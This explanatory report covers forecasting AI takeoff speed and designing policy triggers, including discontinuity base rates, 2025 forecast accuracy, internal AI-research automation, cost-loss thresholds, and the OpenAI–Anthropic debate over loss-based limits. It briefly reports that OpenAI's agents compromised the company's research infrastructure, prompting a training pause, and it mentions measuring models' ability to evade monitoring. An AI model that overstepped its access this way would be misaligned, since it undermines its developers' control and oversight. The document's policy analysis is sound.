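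### How often technologies jump

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts searched the history of technology for abrupt progress, hoping to find a base rate. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. It calls a jump worth 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one worth at least 100 years "large". A jump is "robust" if it clearly departs from the past trend.

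The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one moderate or large jump, and 15 had a large one. Ten events produced large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported the same ten events when the project covered 37 trends.

These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the project began with technologies that people had suggested as likely examples. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count that found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 32% of its trends. If closer study confirmed about a third of the 12, the comparable figure would be 4 in 50, or 8%.

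Both percentages measure the share of technologies that jumped at some point in their history, so neither is the probability of a sudden AI takeoff. The dispute about takeoff concerns only the few years around human-level AI. If jumps happen at random times, the chance of one in those years is much lower. Yudkowsky claims that the timing isn't random and that a jump is more likely in that period.

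Another problem is that the AI Impacts study measures a jump by the years of progress it equals at the previous rate. If something improves by 1% a year, a jump worth a century multiplies it by only 2.7. METR's time horizon has historically doubled about every 210 days, and a century at that rate would multiply it by a number with 53 digits. Even a jump worth ten years would multiply it by about 170,000, taking an AI from one-hour tasks to tasks that need 85 years of a person's working time. AI could therefore go from human level to superintelligence in a few months without a jump that AI Impacts would have counted. Although the study is a reasonable guide to how often slow trends break, it is a poor guide to how quickly a fast trend can get from one milestone to another.

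### What forecasters got right about 2025

Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions about AI progress in 2025. The median forecasts for tests of AI ability were mostly close to the actual results.

| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
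| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters made their largest error on revenue. They had started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error, because many expected revenue to double or triple and it grew by a factor of about 4.8. They also missed some risks. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did.

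This record is better evidence about one-year extrapolation than about takeoff. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Erdil differ mainly over how much benchmark scores indicate about progress toward AGI, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts doesn't help resolve their dispute.

The revenue figure fits Christiano's view somewhat better, since he expects weaker AI to be worth a lot before the strongest AI exists. But $30 billion is about 0.03% of the world economy, so Yudkowsky could accept a far larger AI industry and still predict that economic growth will stay near its trend until the strongest AI exists.

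### One prize problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute selected seven mathematical questions as the Millennium Prize Problems. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of them by 2040. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

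The result supports the experts who gave high probabilities, and its early timing strengthens that support. Spreading a 60% probability over fifteen years at a constant hazard gives about a 6% chance of success in the first year. The same calculation gives about 2% for a forecaster at 30%, the top of the panel's lowest quarter, and about 10% for one at 81%, the bottom of its highest quarter. Someone who had trusted the 30% and 81% forecasters equally should now favor the more confident one by between four and five to one.

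That justifies an update, but a surprise on one question can't show whether a forecaster's other probabilities were too low. The experts also never said how they would spread their probability over the years.

The proof is even weaker evidence about takeoff speed. It shows that AI reached a high level in mathematics earlier than most of the panel expected, but not how quickly it improved. Solving a famous problem also looks sudden even if the ability behind it grew gradually, because the problem counts as unsolved until then. To learn about speed, researchers would need to know how long AI took to go from helping with ordinary research problems to solving this one, and whether other fields are following at a similar pace.

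### AI research done by AI

Measurements from inside AI companies bear more directly on the feedback loop. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published on September 6, 2026, gives figures for the company's own research staff. Before June, its coding agents worked fewer hours in total than its researchers. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, although they had more chips to run them on.

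OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these numbers. As agents take over some tasks, the rest become the bottleneck, and chips also limit progress. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The average hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

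Anthropic measures how much of its research AI leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and had its model, Claude, investigate how people and AI carried them out. Separate copies of Claude then rated the tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

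Steady improvement could have caused the share of AI-led tasks to rise from 1% to 26% in six months, even though the rise looks explosive. Suppose the degree of AI involvement varies across tasks along a bell curve, and the whole curve moves toward autonomy at a constant rate. If the share rose from 1% to 26% in the first six months, it would reach about 85% in the next six. It would then level off, because there would be few tasks left that AI didn't already lead.

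The opposite can happen to the speed of research. If AI does a fraction *a* of the work in no time at all and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes

1 / (1 − a)

times as fast. At 26%, the speed-up is only about 1.35. If the fraction then rose by a steady ten percentage points a year, research would be twice as fast at 50%, five times as fast at 80% and ten times as fast at 90%. Gradual automation would lead to a late and very steep acceleration, unless a shortage of chips or something else held it back.

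These measurements fit Christiano's expectation that AI too weak to replace researchers would still speed up their work, but they don't rule out Yudkowsky's view. In one scenario he sketched in 2021, an AI company uses an early system on a dozen internal experiments, including building smaller AIs, shortly before a later version takes off. The two views differ most over what happens once people no longer slow down the last part of the work, and neither company has reached that point.

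The pace also depends on decisions that capability trends don't include. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, after signs that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it restricted work on that class of model. The computing power assigned to the class fell by 59% within a week, but researchers moved capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

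## How policy triggers should use combined forecasts

A *trigger* is a rule, fixed in advance, that starts a policy as soon as a stated condition is met. For example, a legislature might decide now what condition would give regulators the power to halt large training runs, so that it doesn't have to debate this during a takeoff. The condition can be a calendar date, a forecast probability, a measured capability or a measured rate of change. A combined forecast can improve any of these triggers, but each can fail in a different way if takeoff is short.

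| Condition | What a combined forecast adds | How the trigger fails if takeoff is short |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | The chance that takeoff comes before the date | Takeoff may be over before the date arrives |
| Forecast probability | The hazard for the period the policy would cover | The probability may reach the threshold too late, or never |
| Measured capability | The likely time between the capability and takeoff | AI may pass the threshold and start a takeoff between two tests |
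| Measured rate of change | The pace that each group of forecasters expects before takeoff | Takeoff may end before anyone has enough measurements |

A trigger set to a calendar date needs no measurement, and companies can't manipulate it. The panel's median date is usually too late. If the five forecasters who named 2027, 2029, 2032, 2038 and 2050 are equally credible, a law that takes effect in 2032 has a 40% chance of arriving after takeoff and a 20% chance of arriving in the same year. A legislature willing to accept a 10% chance of being late should choose the date at which the linear pool reaches 10%. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for an automated coder reached 10% in mid-2027, five years before his median. Since a calendar date stays fixed when new evidence appears, it works best as a backstop for a trigger that responds to evidence.

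### A 25% threshold

Suppose a panel is split into two equally weighted camps. The early camp is sure that takeoff will begin between 2027 and 2029 and spreads its probability evenly over those three years. The late camp is sure it will begin after 2040. A government decides to act at the start of any year in which the pooled hazard (the chance that takeoff begins that year if it hasn't already) is at least 25%.

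For 2027 the early camp gives a hazard of one in three and the late camp gives zero, so the pooled hazard is half of one in three, or 16.7%. If 2027 passes quietly, two things change. The early camp now has only two years left, so its hazard for 2028 rises to one in two. But it has also lost some credibility, because it thought a quiet 2027 less likely than the late camp did. If *w* is the early camp's weight and *h* its hazard for the year, its weight after a quiet year is

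w′ = w(1 − h) / (1 − wh).

| Start of | Early camp's weight | Early camp's hazard | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 2028 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 2029 | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| 2030 | 0% | None left | 0% until 2041 |

The government therefore acts only at the start of 2029. If the early camp is right, there is a two-in-three chance that takeoff has begun by then.

Other ways of combining the forecasts do worse here. Quantile averaging takes the average of each of the early camp's dates and the corresponding date from the late camp, so the earliest date it can give is 2034, halfway between 2027 and 2041. Its hazard is zero until then, so a government that relied on it would do nothing during the whole period that half the panel had warned about.

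### Setting the threshold from costs

Nothing in the forecasts makes 25% the right threshold. Weather forecasters have a standard way to choose one, called the cost-loss rule. If acting costs C, and acting in time avoids a loss of L, then acting saves pL on average when the probability is *p*. It is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L.

A 25% threshold makes sense only if the loss avoided is four times the cost of acting. If the loss is ten times the cost, the government should act at 10%, which means acting in 2027.

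Suppose the policy costs C for each year it runs and avoids a loss of 10C if takeoff begins during that year. A government that acts from 2027 pays for 2.5 years on average, because it stops paying if takeoff begins. It has a 50% chance of avoiding the loss, so its expected net saving is 5C − 2.5C, or 2.5C. A government that waits for the combined forecast to reach 25% has an expected net saving of only 1C. It spends less, but it is unprotected in the two years to which the early camp assigns most of its probability.

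The rule is harder to apply to the worst outcomes. If the possible loss is a thousand times the cost, the threshold is 0.1%, and few forecasters could say whether their probability of takeoff next year is above or below that. The decision then depends almost entirely on the estimate of L, which people dispute even more than they dispute when takeoff will happen. C can also be very large, since halting AI development would delay its benefits. The rule works better for modest measures, such as training inspectors or drafting emergency laws. Officials can estimate the costs of these measures, and the thresholds are low enough that a divided panel's combined forecast would already exceed them.

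### A camp that keeps moving its dates

In the example, the early camp is proved wrong if 2029 passes without a takeoff, but real forecasters revise their dates. Suppose that at the start of each year the early camp spreads its probability evenly over the next three years, and the panel's organizers keep giving it half the weight. The pooled hazard is then 16.7% every year. A government with a 25% threshold never acts, and one with a 10% threshold acts every year for as long as the late camp's dates are far off. After ten years without a takeoff, the government with the 10% threshold has spent 10C, as much as the loss it was trying to avoid.

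The error is leaving the early camp's weight at 50% after ten quiet years. That camp gave a one-in-three hazard every year, which implies a probability of (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, for ten quiet years in a row, while the late camp thought they were certain. Updating on this record would cut the early camp's weight to about 1.7% and the pooled hazard to about 0.6%. If the weights were updated each year, a government with a 10% threshold would act in 2027, 2028 and 2029, then stop in 2030, when the pooled hazard would be down to 7.6%.

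Forecasters can have good reasons to move their dates, such as learning that a data center was late, and the organizers shouldn't punish them for it. But an old forecast that went wrong still counts as a miss, so the panel needs to keep its earlier forecasts, with the date of each, and score them before deciding how much weight to give the new ones.

### Time to start

Most policies take time to start working. Suppose this one takes two years. A decision at the start of 2027 gives protection from the start of 2029, so the pool gives a one-in-three chance that takeoff comes too soon and a one-in-six chance that it comes during the policy's first year. The one-in-six chance still justifies acting if the loss is ten times the cost. A decision at the start of 2028 gives protection only from 2030, after the early camp's last date, so the start of 2027 is the government's one chance to act on that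 camp's warning. Under the rule of waiting for 25%, the policy would be in place in 2031.

For a slow policy, the useful probability is therefore the chance that takeoff begins while the policy would be in force. A hazard for the coming year doesn't give this, because the forecast has to extend past the date when the policy would start. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, by Kanchwala, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that research by AI could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. If they come that early, a policy that needs two years to start would miss the first of them.

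Humanitarian agencies have used triggers with lead times for disasters. Under forecast-based finance, donors agree in advance to release money when a forecast passes a threshold, before the disaster strikes. In 2020 the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund tried this for floods in Bangladesh. Agencies began to prepare when a longer-range forecast gave more than a 50% chance of a flood of the size expected once in five years. They sent help only if a forecast five days ahead confirmed the danger. Both conditions were met that July, and the fund released about $5.2 million. Some households received about $53 in cash before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues evaluated the transfers and found that these households were 36% less likely than similar ones to go a day without eating during the flood.

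The two stages follow the logic of the cost-loss rule, because preparing costs little and a weaker forecast is therefore enough to justify it. A government could treat AI the same way by drafting powers and hiring staff at a low probability threshold and using the powers at a higher one.

Rivers flood repeatedly, however, so forecasters can check whether floods follow half of their 50% forecasts. Nobody can check forecasts of AI takeoff this way. The Bangladesh results support paying for preparation before a forecast disaster, but they don't justify 50%, or any other number, as a threshold for AI.

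### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies mostly base their policy triggers on measured capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have published safety frameworks. In these, they name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, and explain how test results will affect decisions to develop or release a model. One such capability is helping people with only basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for it, researchers can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much more often those with help succeed.

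OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August 2026 after signs of critical hacking abilities, which shows that a capability threshold can change what a company does. People who disagree by decades about when takeoff will happen can still agree on whether a model has met the threshold, because this depends on what has already happened and not on a forecast.

It is hard to show that a model has *not* met the threshold. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how quickly models have mastered fixed tests. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was a hard test in early 2024 but nearly useless for ruling out higher ability a year later. Once a model answers almost everything correctly, the test shows only that its ability is at least that high. The developer then has to decide whether to treat the threshold as passed, just when doing so is most burdensome.

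A threshold should also allow for growth in capability between tests and while safeguards are being installed. At twice its historical pace, METR's time horizon would grow by a factor of 3.3 in six months and 11 in a year. If a developer tests every six months and needs another six to install safeguards, it should therefore set its threshold at about an eleventh of the horizon it considers dangerous. At the historical pace, about a third would be enough. A panel can help by forecasting how fast capability will grow after the threshold is reached. If the panel is divided and the faster forecasts are right, a margin based on the slower ones would be far too small, so the developer should look at the whole range of forecasts, not the median.

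Thresholds also cover only the dangers that someone thought to list. Anthropic's evaluations of its model Claude Mythos Preview included a broader measure, which merges many benchmarks into one score. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the usual version, each model has an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty *b*, and the model's expected score is

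1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Models that took different tests can then share a scale. A rise in θ shows that a model has become better at tests in general, though it doesn't reveal which dangerous things the model can now do.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based on a different broad measure. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower loss.

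Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be and thought OpenAI might not yet be testing for them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal that followed, in which developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

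Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed this as a general policy on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the post gives no figure for the first limit and names nobody to enforce it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on an opening offer, but it is a fair criticism of the proposal as a policy trigger, because without a number there is no way to tell when the limit has been reached.

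Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, he published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they practice tasks for rewards. Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argued that a company could change its training to make the reported loss worse without making the model less capable. And a limit on pretraining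 alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI behaving in ways its developers didn't intend.

OpenAI's published curve supports the first objection. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. A trigger based on loss would not have fired during those three years of rapid progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the same gap between loss and capability in open-weight models. Among models with equal loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75%. If leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a cap on loss could at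 most halve the speed of progress. The delay would be useful, but a one-year takeoff would still finish within two years.

The numbers aren't comparable between companies either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If the first divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.70 per token. If the second divides it into 1,250, its loss is 0.56, and the second model seems to have passed a limit that the first has not reached. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

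Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry both companies. But they are harder to standardize, and Kaplan acknowledges that loss has the advantage of letting researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Neither company has predictions of which capabilities will appear at which loss, but a forecasting panel could supply them. Commenting on OpenAI's chart, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had made such predictions. Organizers could ask, for example, for the probability that a model with a loss of 0.68 can run an AI research project alone. If most forecasters gave 2% at one loss and 30% at the next, there would be a case for placing the first limit between those two losses.

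### Triggers based on the pace of change

A trigger based on the measured pace of progress can detect the acceleration in a sudden takeoff, but it may fire too late because measuring a pace takes time. Suppose a regulator averages the pace of progress over the past 12 months and will act when the average reaches twice the old pace. If progress suddenly doubles in speed, the average is 1.5 times the old pace after six months, and the trigger fires after a year. If progress speeds up fourfold, the trigger fires after four months. A takeoff lasting a few months could be over by then. A shorter averaging period would react faster but produce more false alarms.

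The margin of error can also be wide. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so a regulator would be unsure whether Anthropic had reached a threshold of twice that rate.

The choice of units can also make an acceleration appear or disappear. If an AI's chance of beating a fixed opponent rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the second gain looks smaller than the first, but the two are equal on the Elo scale used in chess. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* concludes that typical benchmark scores can roughly rank models and show whether AI has passed a milestone, but are very unreliable evidence of a jump or a slowdown. These scores are therefore better suited to capability triggers. Agreement between two measures can also mislead. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that a shared measurement artifact may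 explain why the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon both seemed to accelerate in 2024.

Physical and economic quantities have better units, but they may respond late. On Yudkowsky's view, economic growth gives no warning. The length of AI research projects might be a good compromise, because it has natural units and should shrink early if AI begins to speed up its own development. A regulator can then use a combined forecast to interpret the trigger. If the early camp expects project length to have halved by a year before takeoff and the late camp expects no change by then, a halving would be evidence for the early camp's view.

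### Agreement for opposite reasons

A pooled probability can fall below the threshold even when there is good reason to act. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, illustrates this with two members of a central bank committee. Laura, an expert on jobs, thinks there is a 90% chance that a rise in interest rates will do little harm to the labor market, but only a 10% chance that it will do little harm to real estate. Ray, an expert on real estate, gives 10% for the labor market and 90% for real estate. Both give a 9% chance that the rise will do little harm to either, so a linear pool also gives 9%, whatever their weights. Hill calls this *spurious unanimity* because their opposing views of the two markets produce the same number.

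A panel on AI could easily be in the same situation. One adviser, who builds AI agents, gives a 90% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2028 and a 10% chance that an intelligence explosion will follow if it does. The other, who studies how research speeds up, gives 10% and 90% respectively. Both put the chance of an explosion that starts this way at 9%, just below a 10% threshold. But the probability is 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if the government trusts each adviser on their own subject, and 1% (0.1 × 0.1) if it trusts each on the other's subject.

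Hill proposes combining people's beliefs together with their confidence in each one. Each person sets aside their less confident beliefs until the rest no longer contradict anyone else's. The agent builder would keep the 90% for automation and the other adviser would keep the 90% for an explosion, which together give a high probability. Decision-makers can also demand more confidence when more is at stake. The method depends on people judging their own expertise well, and Hill's examples don't show that they do. But any government that asked the two questions separately would see the problem, whatever rule it used to combine the answers.

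Waiting for the advisers to agree is usually a worse option. *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (Roussos, 2020) discusses the Delphi method, in which organizers circulate a panel's answers, ask those with outlying views for their reasons, and repeat this several times. Participants often move toward the best-known experts rather than the best arguments. More careful ways of building consensus can take too long for urgent decisions. Roussos cautiously recommends linear pooling, but adds that any pooling rule involves hidden value judgments about how to score forecasters. If a panel gives more weight to those who scored well, its choice of scoring method is also a choice about which errors matter most.

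### Planning for early and late dates

Toby Ord argues that governments should plan for the whole range of plausible dates. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from that range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The minister also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't until the events have begun. Ord thinks that most institutions do too little to prepare for early dates.

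Ord also worries that many people who already work on AI risk concentrate on the next few years. New research fields, organizations and books take time to produce results. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have any effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies and governments may be in charge, so plans that depend on today's leaders could be useless.

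One critic agreed with Ord about the uncertainty but still thought that most people should focus on early dates. The critic argued that early takeoffs are probably more dangerous and that a world much like today's is easier to plan for. Work aimed at early dates also tends to remain useful if AI comes later, but work aimed at later dates may be worthless if AI comes soon. Another reader doubted that the field was hedging enough even now, because much research on the wider problems of AI doesn't cover how to solve them if little time remains.

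Suppose that one project helps only if AI arrives within five years and another helps only if it arrives later. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, the first project is better only if it would do more than four times as much good when it is needed. The critic gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and at 50% the first project only has to do more good than the second. People who disagree about priorities may therefore agree about how much good each project would do and disagree only about when AI will arrive. The case for supporting both kinds of project is stronger than either figure suggests, because the tenth team working on the same short-term problem usually adds less than the first.

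Even with a mixed portfolio, governments still want to know which future they are in. The finance ministry in Malcolm Murray's example needs indicators on which the two halves of its panel disagree. In the example of the two camps, a quiet 2027 is weak evidence because it shifts the odds toward the late camp by only three to two. Suppose instead that the early camp gives an 80% chance of seeing a particular sign by the end of 2026, and the late camp gives 20%. If the sign appears, the early camp's weight rises to 80% and the pooled hazard for 2027 rises to 26.7%, above even the 25% threshold. If it doesn't, the hazard falls to 6.7%, below the 10% threshold.

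A good indicator would address the reason forecasters disagree. Kokotajlo and Erdil differ mainly over whether better AI can keep improving AI research without more chips. AI companies could report how much their research speeds up while their computing power hardly grows. OpenAI's figures on its experiments can't be used to answer this question, because its researchers had more chips as well as better agents.

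### What a panel should publish

A government can't work out any of this from a consensus curve. For policy use, a panel should publish each forecaster's answers, without names if necessary, in four forms:

- **Trajectories:** several complete paths from each forecaster, with a probability for each
- **Hazards:** one for each year, along with the weights behind the pooled figure
- **Durations:** a distribution for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, or between two more precise milestones
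- **Conditional forecasts:** what the forecaster expects after a given capability or indicator appears, and with or without a given policy

The last condition is that a trigger should use forecasts that assume the policy won't start. This prevents a circular result. Suppose the hazard is 16.7% without the policy, and the policy would halve it. Forecasters who expect the government to act at 10% might report 8.3%. The government would then do nothing because the figure is below its threshold, and the forecast would be wrong.

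With complete trajectories, a government can also test a trigger before adopting it. For each trajectory, it records when the trigger would fire and whether the policy would start before takeoff. For example, a panel might supply 500 equally likely trajectories, 100 of which contain an abrupt takeoff.

| | Strict trigger | Loose trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fires in time for an abrupt takeoff | 40 paths | 80 paths |
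| Fires too late | 60 paths | 20 paths |
| Fires with no abrupt takeoff | 20 paths | 160 paths |
| Average net saving if the loss avoided is 10 times the cost | 0.56C | 1.08C |
| Average net saving if the loss avoided is 3 times the cost | 0 | −0.04C |

The loose trigger gives twice as many false alarms as useful warnings. It is still much better if the loss is ten times the cost, but slightly worse if the loss is only three times the cost.
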